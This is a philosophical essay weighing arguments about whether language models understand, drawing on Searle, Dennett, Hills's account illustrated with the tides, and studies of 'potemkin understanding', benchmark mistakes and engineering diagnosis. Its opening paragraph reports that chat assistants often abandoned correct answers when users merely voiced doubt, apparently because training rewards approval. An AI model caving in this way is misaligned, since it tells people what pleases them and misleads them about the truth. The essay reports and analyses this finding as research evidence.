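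Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that several chat assistants often gave up correct answers when a user merely expressed doubt. Training on people's approval probably encourages this, since people like to hear that they are right. But better training can reduce the fault, and people also give in to confident objections.

Another weakness of a model's retractions is that it may well repeat a withdrawn claim in the next conversation, because its internal numbers haven't changed. Students would soon stop trusting a professor who did this every day. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points out that models can learn within a conversation and that some systems now have external storage. A system that recorded its corrections and consulted them later would keep its commitments for longer, so how long they last depends on how developers build it.

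Even if a model passed all these tests, a defender of the argument could still say that keeping track of commitments is different from being answerable for them. Nobody can sue the model, and it has no reputation of its own to lose. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* replies that this concerns the model's social status, which people grant or withhold, not its abilities. History supports this reply, since courts have often refused to hear testimony from women or enslaved people, who understood what they had seen as well as anyone else. Brandom's followers can answer that these people always held one another to account, and that a model has never belonged to any such community. This is true so far, but it would be strange if people's decision to hold a system responsible made it understand why ice floats.

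### What evidence could change

Several of these arguments rest on facts we can check. Bender's claim about chance is false taken literally, and the premise that models learn only from text is false of most major models. Experiments can test whether a model gives up claims for good reasons, and the answer may differ between models. It is harder to find out whether text alone contains enough information to recover what its writers meant, but success at tasks like the catapult is evidence that it contains a lot.

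Searle's argument, by contrast, would apply to any text-trained system, however well it performed. The same is true of Bender and Koller's argument if no success could ever count as learning meaning, and of the argument from commitments if what matters is social status. A model's mistakes therefore can't support these versions. The man in the Chinese room answers as well as a native speaker, so someone who cites a court case invented by a model as proof that Searle was right is using a different argument.

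## Why do others hold that a model does understand?

People who think that models understand usually start from the abilities that understanding gives a person. If a student can use all of these abilities on an explanation of the tides, teachers don't ask for further proof that the student understands it, and on this view a model that can do the same should also be judged to understand. Unlike Searle's argument, this one depends on evidence, because a model may turn out to lack some of the abilities.

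### Explaining the tides

In 2016 the philosopher Alison Hills set out a detailed list of these abilities. On Hills's account, someone who understands why something is so has a true belief about the reason and can do six things:

1. follow another person's explanation of it
2. explain it in their own words
3. draw the conclusion from the reason
4. give the reason when told the conclusion
5. draw the right conclusion in a similar case
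6. give the right reason in a similar case

A pupil who has only heard from a teacher that the Moon causes the tides may know why the sea rises without being able to do most of this.

A fuller explanation is that the Moon's pull weakens with distance. It pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the center, and harder on the center than on the far side. This stretches the oceans into two bulges, one facing the Moon and one facing away, and the turning Earth carries each coast through both. (The shapes of coasts and sea beds complicate this a great deal.)

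A pupil who follows the explanation can say that without the far bulge there would be only one high tide a day. The pupil might put the explanation in their own words by comparing the oceans to a rubber ball being stretched. They can work out that most coasts have two high tides a day from just how the pull varies and how the Earth turns, and can give the stretching as the reason when told that a coast has two.

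The Sun provides a similar case. Because tides come from the difference in pull across the Earth, a body's tidal effect is proportional to

*M* / *d*³

where *M* is its mass and *d* its distance, while the pull itself is proportional to *M* / *d*². The Sun has about 27 million times the Moon's mass and is about 390 times as far away. It therefore pulls on the Earth almost 180 times as hard as the Moon does, but its tidal effect is only about 46 percent of the Moon's. A pupil who thinks that tides come from the pull itself will expect the Sun's tides to be enormous. For the sixth ability, we might ask why tides are higher than usual at new moon and full moon. The answer is that the Sun and Moon then stretch the oceans along the same line.

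Woodward's test, which is to ask what would happen if things were different, goes further. He means changing one thing while leaving everything else alone, which separates causes from mere signs. The hand of a tide clock predicts high water very well, but pushing it forward doesn't move the sea. If the Moon were half as far away, its tidal effect would be eight times as strong. A harder question, and one a printed tide table doesn't help with, is what would happen if the Moon circled the Earth in the opposite direction. It now moves the same way as the Earth turns, so a coast takes about 24 hours 50 minutes to catch up with it, and high tides come about 12 hours 25 minutes apart. With the orbit reversed, the coast would meet the Moon again after about 23 hours 5 minutes, and high tides would come about 11 hours 33 minutes apart.

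Defenders think current models have most of these abilities over a very wide range of subjects. The law professors preferred the models' answers about invented facts, which is some evidence of the fifth ability. That study didn't test the other abilities, and a model may have some of them without the rest.

Some philosophers think even the full set wouldn't be enough. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, distinguishes skills from mere abilities. Anyone with good eyesight can see the shapes on an X-ray, but a radiologist has learned through long effort to find the tumor. Stuart counts only the radiologist's skill as understanding, because it is a praiseworthy achievement and the radiologist is responsible for it. He concludes that no current or near-future algorithm has this kind of understanding.

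Stuart's argument is about practical understanding, such as a guitarist's, so it doesn't directly apply to grasping an explanation. It also makes understanding depend on credit. Suppose two students can answer every question about the tides equally well, but one needed a year of work to learn this and the other learned it at once. We might praise the first student more, but hardly anyone would say that only the first understands. Stuart allows for a "deviant" kind of understanding that takes almost no effort, such as learning a new traffic sign. But Stuart attributes this to the task being easy, and the tides are a hard subject even for the quick student.

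### Treating a system as if it understood

Hills also requires a belief, and critics deny that models have any. Daniel Dennett's theory of belief offers a reply. He distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do: calculating from physics, relying on what its designers built it to do, and treating it as an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs and goals. He called the third the intentional stance. Most people who play against a chess program have no other workable method, so they assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. According to Dennett, if the intentional stance predicts a system's behavior reliably and in detail, there is no deeper fact about whether the system really has beliefs. Philosophers call this kind of view interpretationism.

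jacktlab, in *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, uses one of Dennett's thought experiments to defend it. A wire connects two black boxes. Pressing one button on the first box always makes a red light flash on the second, and pressing the other button always makes a green light flash. Each press sends a string of 10,000 bits down the wire, and the string is different every time. An engineer could trace every circuit and predict every flash without ever finding out what the strings that produce a red light have in common. In Dennett's solution, the strings encode sentences. The red light flashes for true ones and the green light for false ones, because the second box checks each sentence against its own store of facts. The engineer can't state this pattern without treating the strings as meaning something.

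The intentional stance is justified only if it helps us make predictions, though. We can predict that a stone will stay where it is by saying that it wants to, but this adds nothing to physics. The stance adds a lot with a language model, since nobody can work through the model's arithmetic by hand. If we say that a model understands the tides, we can predict that it will correct a wrong figure for the time between high tides, and will do so in French if the question is in French.

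A rival description, that the model writes whatever people usually write in that context, also predicts a great deal. Both descriptions predict the same answer to "What causes the tides?" They predict different answers to the question about the reversed Moon, which few people have written about, and to questions that look familiar but have an unusual answer. So this argument supports understanding only where the claim that the model understands predicts its answers better than the rival description does. This may be the case for tides but not for some other subject.

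### The right organization

*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* repeats Dennett's remark that anyone who observed highly capable aliens would be inclined to explain their thinking in terms of beliefs and goals. The aliens' brains might be nothing like ours. Functionalists agree that the material doesn't matter, but they do care how a system works inside. They define a mental state by the part it plays among a system's inputs, outputs and other states, much as we call anything that catches mice a mousetrap, whether it uses a spring or a bucket. Applied to models, the argument goes like this:

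1. To understand the tides is to have internal states with the right connections, so that, for example, a change in the Moon's distance changes the answer about the height of the sea.
2. Brain cells, computer chips or anything else that allows these connections can provide such states.
3. So a model that has states with these connections understands the tides.

A functionalist can therefore deny that Blockhead, the machine that looks up whole conversations in a table, understands anything. Its answers are right, but nothing inside it connects the Moon's distance with the sea. An interpretationist has more trouble denying this, because treating Blockhead as if it understood would predict its answers perfectly. The argument above doesn't establish whether a language model has the right connections, which depends on what happens inside the model.

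Functionalists also disagree about how much of a belief's role in humans a state must play to count as that belief. A person on a beach who believes that the tide is coming in will move their towel, but a model without a body can only advise someone else to do so. The model lacks the belief if moving the towel is essential to it, but may have it if drawing the right conclusions and giving the right advice is enough. Understanding why the tide rises seems to depend much less on having a body than this belief does, since an astronomer can understand tides on a distant planet without being able to do anything about them.

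A common objection is that a model is only doing arithmetic or predicting text. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) calls such objections debunking arguments, because they use a description of the mechanism to dismiss everyday talk about a system's mind. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call one version the redescription fallacy, which is to infer from the goal of pretraining that a model only predicts tokens. Like Keller and Eisenmann, they deny that a simple training goal implies a simple system, and they add that the inference ignores later training. They are right that the inference fails, but its failure doesn't show that models understand.

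### Going whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further in *Going Whole Hog*, tentatively arguing that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with beliefs, desires and plans. They start from the observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it correctly. They then argue that anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean, and that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and so believes them. They add that answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. On their view, anyone who accepts the first observation is under pressure to accept the rest, the "whole hog" of the title.

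Many critics would reject the first observation, since whether ChatGPT understands the question is what is in dispute. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at noticing minds, with an accuracy they would put at well over 99 percent. We almost never think that a refrigerator has beliefs or that a neighbor has none. A great many users judge that language models say and believe things, and Cappelen and Dever take this as strong evidence that the models do.

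But people earned this record in a world where nearly everything that could hold a conversation was a person. The rule "whatever converses has a mind" would have worked just as well there, and its success would be no evidence that it holds for the first machines that converse. Cappelen and Dever answer a version of this worry by saying that we don't seem to rely on a thing's outward form, because we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures that look nothing like us. But the author of a story decides whether a creature in it has a mind, so readers who go along with the story can hardly be wrong about that.

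They treat good answers as evidence of understanding, not as what understanding consists in, so their argument doesn't depend on functionalism, and they can accept that Searle's room and Blockhead are possible. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, they say, we conclude that Jones is the murderer, and we don't become less confident just because an innocent person could conceivably be standing there. Anyone defending Jones has to produce a specific fact. Similarly, anyone who doubts that models understand has to name something that understanding requires and show that models lack it.

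This also weakens the objection that performance is only evidence of understanding. Cappelen and Dever can agree, since evidence is all they claim to have. The question is then how strong the evidence is, which depends on how likely the same answer would be without understanding. In terms of odds,

odds after the answer = odds before × *P*(answer if it understands) / *P*(answer if it doesn't)

Suppose we start with even odds that a model understands, and a system that understands would always answer correctly. If a system without understanding would answer correctly only one time in a hundred, a correct answer raises the probability that the model understands from 50 to 99 percent. If a system without understanding would answer correctly nine times in ten, the probability rises to only about 53 percent.

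By this measure, correctly naming the capital of France is very weak evidence that a model understands, because the answer appears countless times in its training text. Similarly, Jones standing over a corpse would be weaker evidence of his guilt if innocent people in the town were trained to do the same. A correct answer to the question about the reversed Moon is much stronger evidence, and a long series of such answers is stronger still. The formula also explains why no performance would persuade a convinced follower of Searle, whose odds start at zero and stay at zero after any number of correct answers.

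### People who can't explain a zipper

Critics often cite models' mistakes as evidence that they don't understand. Cappelen and Dever reply that humans make such mistakes too. An eight-year-old contradicts herself, makes things up and walks away mid-conversation, yet nobody doubts that she has beliefs. They add that a strange mistake may have an ordinary cause. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. When Cappelen and Dever gave ChatGPT a version in which the boat could carry everything, it still gave the long solution, which takes several trips. When they told it to read carefully and not to assume it had seen the puzzle before, it put everything in the boat. They compare ChatGPT to a student who reads too quickly.

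The comparison is fair but limited. The hypothesis that ChatGPT writes what people usually write predicts the first answer at least as well, and ChatGPT had a hint about where to look. That version of ChatGPT is also old, so we can learn little about current models from the example.

Psychologists have found better evidence that people often fall short of the standard critics apply to models. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people think they understand everyday things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, showing how each step caused the next. They also answered a question about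 each item that required understanding its mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding higher before they wrote the explanations than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. Later researchers found the illusion in children too.

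The illusion may have several causes. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. Someone who can't connect a phone to a speaker and asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also count what they could easily look up as something they know.

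*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists have the same illusion about their own explanations. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes ordinary people's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent. Keil thinks science succeeds anyway, partly because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand. If so, depending on explanations that other people worked out doesn't disqualify a model from understanding them, since nearly everyone who explains the tides depends on Newton.

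Parity between models and people can rule out standards that are too high. If a single gap or contradiction showed a total lack of understanding, hardly anyone would understand anything, so a critic who uses that standard should choose a lower one. But a model might not meet the lower standard either, because even if most people don't understand zippers, that doesn't show that a model does.

Writing an explanation exposed the ignorance of Rozenblit and Keil's participants, but it may not expose a model's. Most people who don't know how a zipper works get stuck when they try to explain it, so they lower their rating of how well they understand it. Developers train models to write convincing accounts of almost anything, so a model may not get stuck even if it doesn't understand the subject. Asking for an explanation is therefore a good test of a person's understanding but a much poorer test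 of a model's. A fairer comparison would use questions like the one that participants answered about each mechanism, provided that no one had published the answers.

### Does understanding need experience?

One objection is that understanding involves conscious experience, and that a model has none. Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their book, partly because they aren't sure the word names a single thing. They also think we can study belief and reasoning without addressing consciousness, as researchers do with animals.

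Masley (2026), who writes a blog about AI and philosophy, answers the objection in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* by using Ned Block's distinction between two kinds of consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to be someone, such as how the cold sea feels to a swimmer. Access consciousness is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once, so that the swimmer can report the cold, remember it and decide to get out. Masley doesn't claim that any AI has phenomenal consciousness. He argues that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness, and that where they do, they depend on aspects of access consciousness that current models can replicate. He also claims that current models have everything that real thinking and understanding require, though not that they can do all the thinking people can.

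Masley suspects that many people resist this view because of a mistaken picture of their own minds, which he calls folk Cartesianism. *AI and Folk Cartesianism* lists the three main intuitions in this picture: that a unified self watches our mental processes from above, that we know our own experience with complete certainty, and that all knowledge rests on that experience. Anyone who thinks this way will expect understanding to need an inner observer. *Ideas from philosophy I use to think about AI* explains that Masley's own starting points include functionalism and physicalism, the view that everything is physical. But he says his case doesn't rest on any one controversial theory, because most leading theories of mind support his claims or at least make them likely enough to take seriously.

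He also argues that words first used only for people or animals can come to apply to machines. Only people and animals lifted things before there were machines, but nobody objects to saying that a forklift lifts a crate. Similarly, "computer" was once a job title for people. Masley thinks it is a mistake to use a human word for AI when the word implies abilities the AI lacks, and equally a mistake to avoid the word when doing so implies that the AI lacks abilities it has. He thinks the choice matters in practice because people who say that AI can't really think often conclude that it can't discover anything new.

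The forklift is a good example for someone who already holds an ability-based account of understanding. Lifting a crate is just raising it, so nothing is missing when a machine does it. But a thermometer doesn't feel cold, however accurately it registers that a room is cold. The forklift example doesn't show whether "understand" is more like "lift" or more like "feel".

The illusion of explanatory depth gives some support to Masley's side. The people who overrated their understanding of zippers presumably felt that they understood them, and their explanations showed that they didn't. So understanding can't consist in that feeling. But this shows only that conscious experience isn't enough for understanding, and a critic can still hold that it is necessary.

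*Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) imagines such a case: a chatbot called Z that outperforms people at every task but is assumed to have no subjective experience. Z is modeled on the philosophers' zombie, a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner life. The paper uses Z to separate two definitions of machine understanding, one that requires experience and one that doesn't, and argues that researchers often mix them up. Z understands the tides better than anyone if understanding doesn't require experience, but not at all if it does, and a harder exam wouldn't change either conclusion. People who think understanding requires experience have to say what Z is missing when it correctly works out the tides under a reversed Moon and explains every step.

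## Can a model use what it explains?

A good explanation usually counts as proof of understanding because it can be used to answer many questions. For example, a solid floats when it is less dense than the liquid around it. Someone who knows this rule and has the densities of 100 solids and 100 liquids can answer 10,000 questions about what floats on what. A teacher who hears a pupil state the rule assumes the pupil could answer them, so doesn't ask.

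Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, turn this idea into a calculation. They define understanding entirely by how well a system answers questions, so theirs is an ability-based account. A system understands a subject if its average score on questions about it reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and if it almost never gives a ridiculous answer, meaning one that deserves a score of zero. To decide how rare "almost never" is, they ask how long a test the system should survive. If it should get through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer 95 percent of the time, the chance *r* of such an answer on any one question has to satisfy

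(1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰ ≥ 0.95

This allows about one ridiculous answer in 2,000 questions.

Nobody can ask every question about a subject, so an examiner has to take a random sample. About 1,000 questions are often enough to estimate the average score, but showing that ridiculous answers are rare takes about 10,000. Grading that many answers by hand at $10 each costs $100,000, and the examiner has to repeat the test whenever the developer retrains the model.

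Explanations make this cheaper. Suppose that half the questions are about multiplication and half about literature. If the system states a correct method of multiplying, the examiner can give it full marks on every multiplication question without asking any. The overall score is then

*s* = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × *s*(literature)

and only the literature score is still uncertain. In this example, each literature question improves the estimate as much as four questions from the whole test would have done.

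The saving depends on two assumptions, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge. The system must have used the method it described (whether models report their own reasoning correctly is a separate question), and it must apply that method reliably to every question the method covers. They also accept only exact procedures as explanations, such as a formula or code, because a model can write an explanation that sounds good but is worthless.

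One example is a conversation with ChatGPT from November 2023. The user asked which of two events, B and C, began first. B took place during a third event, A, while C began after A did and ended before B did. Either B or C could have begun first. If B lasted from two o'clock to six, C could have lasted from three to five or from half past one to five. ChatGPT explained step by step that B began first. When the user reminded it that events have duration, it apologized and explained step by step that C began first.

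### Tests built for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that models often fail to apply concepts they can explain correctly. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it then tried to use the scheme, its lines didn't rhyme, and it seemed to recognize this when asked about them. Mancoridis and colleagues call such cases potemkins, after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly façades.

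They begin by asking why a few questions are enough to test a person. Let *X* be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and possible examples of one. An interpretation of the concept is a function

*f* : *X* → {0, 1}

that gives 1 to every text it counts as correct and 0 to every other. Only one interpretation, *f*\*, is right. People can have various wrong ones, but not very many, because they misunderstand things in regular ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, when it should have seven, will make the same mistake in every haiku.

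| Interpretation | "The lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A poem with 5, 7 and 5 | A poem with 5, 8 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one, *f*\* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A person who thinks the middle line has eight | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A person who thinks any three lines will do | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A possible model | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by having *f*\*. If the table lists all the ways people misunderstand haikus, the question about the definition is a keystone by itself, because both of the mistaken people get it wrong. The model defines a haiku correctly but misjudges both poems. A model has potemkin understanding when it agrees with *f*\* on every question in a keystone but disagrees with it on some other question.

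An exam designed for people is therefore a safe test of models only if models don't have misunderstandings that people don't have. A model that gets 95 percent on a random sample of exam questions will still get about 95 percent on other questions of the same kind. But, as with GPT-4's bar exam score, we can't infer that the model can do things the exam doesn't test.

### How often the models failed

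To measure the gap, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models defined each one, and 94.2 percent of the 224 definitions were correct. For each correct definition, the researchers looked at how the model did on three further tasks.

In the classification task, the model had to say whether something was an example of the concept. The literary examples included poems from recent competitions, which the models couldn't have seen in training. Economics PhD students wrote the examples for game theory. For the biases, psychologists judged 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

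In the generation task, the model had to write an example of the concept that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In the editing task, the model had to change something so that it became an example of the concept or stopped being one.

The researchers report a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. A model that guesses will get half of the yes-or-no classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate for that task to make guessing give a rate of 1. A rate of 0.55 means that about 27.5 percent of the answers were wrong. They did not double the other two rates, so the models failed 40 percent of the time at generation and editing.

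The averages also hide large differences between subjects. If we undo the doubling and average the published rates of the seven models, the shares of wrong answers are:

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models did worst at generating examples in game theory, where Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed on all nine concepts. But this task required much more than knowing the concept. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, for example, each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other player nothing to gain by changing strategy. A prompt might ask for a game in which Player 1 takes Action 1 with probability 0.3. The model then had to find payoffs for Player 2 that satisfy

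0.3(*a* − *b*) = 0.7(*d* − *c*)

where *a* and *b* are what Player 2 gets from each of two actions if Player 1 takes Action 1, and *c* and *d* are what Player 2 gets if Player 1 takes Action 2. The numbers 9, 2, 1 and 4 work. Many students who can define the concept would get this wrong without pen and paper, so a failure here may show weak arithmetic more than a poor grasp of equilibrium.

The models were much better at writing examples of the psychological biases than at judging them. Psychologists rejected only 16 percent of the examples the models wrote, but the models disagreed with psychologists about 35 percent of the judgments on Reddit posts. Some of these posts are hard to judge. In one, a 19-year-old man worries because his girlfriend is secretive and never lets him see her phone. The models had to judge whether he was showing "naive cynicism", the tendency to assume that other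 people have selfish motives. Three psychologists voted on each label, and another three might well have voted differently. If 10 percent of the labels were wrong, a model with perfect judgment would still have a potemkin rate of 0.20, because the doubling applies to errors in the labels too.

Even so, this is unlikely to explain all the failures. The examples in game theory have definite answers, and the models still misclassified 21 percent of them. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a reasoning trace before it answers, got only 9 percent wrong. This suggests that some of the other models' failures came from answering too quickly.

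### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misapplies a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, like the person who counts eight syllables, or it may have no stable idea of it. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. They then showed each model its own text in a separate conversation and asked whether it was an example of the concept.

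On average, these models contradicted themselves 11 percent of the time, which a model with a consistent mistake would not do. (The published score, 0.22, is again double this rate.) The rate was 32 percent for GPT-4o and less than 2 percent for o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, contradicted itself less often than its sister model V3, which doesn't. These contradictions are a problem for the framework as well as for the models, because if GPT-4o accepts a text in one conversation and rejects it in the next, it has no single interpretation *f* to compare with *f*\*.

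Peter West and colleagues proposed an earlier form of this idea in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), subtitled "What it can create, it may not understand". According to Leyton-Brown and Shoham, the paper distinguishes the ability to produce expert work from the ability to understand it, and suggests that the two abilities may be related differently in people and models. For example, we expect someone who can write a good sonnet to recognize one, but a model may write good sonnets and judge them poorly.

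Mancoridis and colleagues also automated the search for potemkins, so that it needs no experts and works for any subject. They gave a model a question from a standard test. If the model answered correctly, they asked it to write five more questions about the same concept and answer them. They also asked it to write a version of each answer with a subtle mistake. The same model then graded the answers without being told which ones contained the mistakes. By the model's own standards, about 31 percent of the grades were wrong, which the researchers report as a potemkin rate of 0.62.

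In one example, Claude correctly said that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then invented a case in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers, and correctly said that the two people were third cousins. But when Claude graded that answer, it disagreed.

The researchers call 0.62 a lower bound. When a model rejects an answer it had presented as correct, either the answer or the grade is wrong, but the method misses any mistake the model makes in both. The models therefore made at least that many errors, but the errors were not necessarily about the concept. A model may misread its own badly worded question or slip in the arithmetic. It may also fail to make an answer wrong when asked to, then correctly grade it as right. And overlooking a deliberately subtle mistake may only show careless proofreading.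 So 0.62 is better evidence that the models are unreliable than that they lack the concepts.

### Would people do better?

A potemkin is, by definition, a combination of right and wrong answers that no person would give. To show that models have potemkins, we need to know how people answer, and Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to a human comparison group. They give examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they picked them for that purpose.

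A post on LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorize a definition and can't use it. This is plainly true, and it means that a definition alone isn't a keystone for people either. Teachers know this, which is why they set problems, and why Hills's list of abilities includes more than explaining. The post still doubts that people who had defined the concepts correctly would fail as often as the models did, and takes the results as some evidence that the models generalize badly. (It also objects to the doubling, but mistakenly halves the rates for generation and editing, which makes the models look better than they were.)

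Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the point about memorized definitions. They tried larger keystones, in which a model had to define the concept and also classify some examples correctly, and then checked whether it could answer ten more questions without a mistake. Enlarging the keystone helped only modestly. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard, since someone who is right 90 percent of the time will get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time.

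The people who overrated their knowledge of zippers had the reverse gap. They could use a zipper but couldn't explain how it works. The published rates may be too high, but if models tend to explain concepts they can't use, that still supports the framework's central claim that a test can be good for people and bad for models.

The rates are out of date, since the newest models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, came out in January 2025. Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which required applying many definitions correctly, though it sometimes took more than one attempt. It is no longer plausible that the best models are generally unable to use concepts.

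### Easy questions, asked many times

The best models of late 2026 still make mistakes that look absurd, but they make them rarely and irregularly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They arranged the questions in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants, and asked every question six times.

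The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get a whole family right if it had to answer each of the four questions correctly four times. The score for one question is the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all correct. If five of the six were correct, 5 of the 15 ways to pick four tries avoid the mistake, so the score is one third. The score for a family is the product of the scores for its four questions, so one wrong answer in 24 tries lowers the family's score to one third. On this measure, the five best models averaged 86 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4 percent.

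These questions are much harder for models than everyday ones, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of several slightly older models had failed. The researchers also didn't ask the models to explain anything, so the results don't measure the gap between explaining and applying, but they do help show what kind of mistakes current models make.

If a model misunderstood something, we would expect it to fail all four questions in a family, just as the person who counts eight syllables gets every haiku wrong. This rarely happened. Among the twelve best models, between 61 and 85 percent of the families with any mistake had mistakes in only one question. Misperceiving a picture, for example by miscounting objects that partly hide one another, caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. This is a real fault, but it isn't a failure to understand what the objects are.

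Two less common kinds of mistake are closer to potemkins. In 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or ignored a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question, as ChatGPT did with the farmer whose boat could hold everything. In a few dozen other cases, mostly with small, fast models, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. A reader who saw only the steps would have concluded that the model could do the task.

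Models also make different mistakes from people. Kelly and colleagues compared how hard each type of question was for people and for models. The people's scores came from all 315 candidate questions and the models' scores from the 136 originals the researchers kept, so only the order of the types is comparable. Across 19 types the correlation was −0.64, so types that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Mancoridis and colleagues' argument depends on this kind of difference, and here it appears in current models. An exam that catches people's mistakes may therefore miss the ones models make.

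The results also show how strict Leyton-Brown and Shoham's standard is. Even GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong in 2.2 percent of its tries, over 40 times the rate of ridiculous answers they suggest allowing. The comparison is unfair to the model, though, because their standard requires a random sample of questions and these were chosen to make models fail. People would do no better by that standard, since they got 9 percent of the original questions wrong, even after the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three out of four people could answer.

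### Succeeding for the wrong reason

Answering a question about a haiku or a mug takes one step, but in practical work people use an explanation to decide what to do next and then check whether that action worked. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested how models handle this process on two engineering tasks, mainly using Claude Opus 4.5. At each step, the model looked at measurements, said what it thought the problem was, chose a change, and saw the result.

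In one task, the model tried to make small programs run faster by changing instructions to the compiler, the software that translates code into a form the processor can run. In the other, it tried to improve the training of a small image classifier by changing hyperparameters, settings such as the size of each training step. Chacón Sartori recorded how often the model's adjustments improved the result and how often the measurements changed as its explanation predicted.

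| Task | The change worked | The explanation held up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler tuning | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

In compiler tuning, the model often succeeded for a reason other than the one it gave. For example, it proposed that one program process several numbers at once to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor doesn't find the data it needs in its small, fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3 percent faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2 percent, so something else must have caused the improvement.

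In hyperparameter tuning, the model's diagnoses were usually right, but the changes it made often didn't solve the problem. In one case, it correctly attributed unstable training to a switch in training method. It then limited the size of the updates, a standard remedy, but the classifier's error on new images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

Chacón Sartori thinks the difference comes from what the model can observe. In compiler tuning, the measurements reveal little about what is happening in the processor, so the model relies on rules of thumb from its training text. Those rules often work, but the reasons that come with them may not apply. In hyperparameter tuning, the measurements show the problem almost directly, so diagnosing it is easier than knowing what to do about it. The diagnosis may even be too easy to be much evidence of understanding, since a model that can see the updates growing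 wildly needs little insight to say that training is unstable.

The two differences are 61 points apart, but this figure is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 33 to 91. Two tasks can't show how common the pattern is, as Chacón Sartori acknowledges. They also can't show that visibility causes it, because the tasks differ in other ways, such as the number of changes the model could choose from.

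The measure of whether an explanation held up is also rough, because a measurement can change for an unrelated reason and a correct explanation may not show up in the measurements. Chacón Sartori estimates the resulting uncertainty at 10 to 15 points. If we shift both explanation rates by 15 points in the direction that weakens the result, the differences shrink to +16 and −15, so the pattern holds.

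An inconsistency in the paper's results is more worrying. In an appendix on how much earlier feedback the model should see, changes to the compiler settings worked at most about a third of the time on average, compared with 72 percent in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the lower figure is right and 41 percent of the explanations were still correct, the model didn't succeed more often than it explained correctly, and half of the pattern disappears. The failures in hyperparameter tuning don't depend on this figure.

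Those failures are weak evidence against understanding in any case. Doctors understand many diseases that they can't cure, and nobody concludes that their diagnoses are empty. Chacón Sartori replies that a doctor usually knows when she can't treat a disease and refers the patient to someone else, whereas the model recommended its changes with the same confidence whether or not they were likely to work. This is a fair criticism of the model's judgment about its own limits, but a doctor can misjudge her limits and still understand the disease.

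The compiler results, if they hold up, are more damaging, because there the explanation itself was often wrong. A person can also have a skill without being able to explain it, like a craftsman who knows where to strike the chisel but can't say why. But Chacón Sartori points out that the model, unlike the craftsman, always gives a reason, and its wrong reasons read as well as its right ones.

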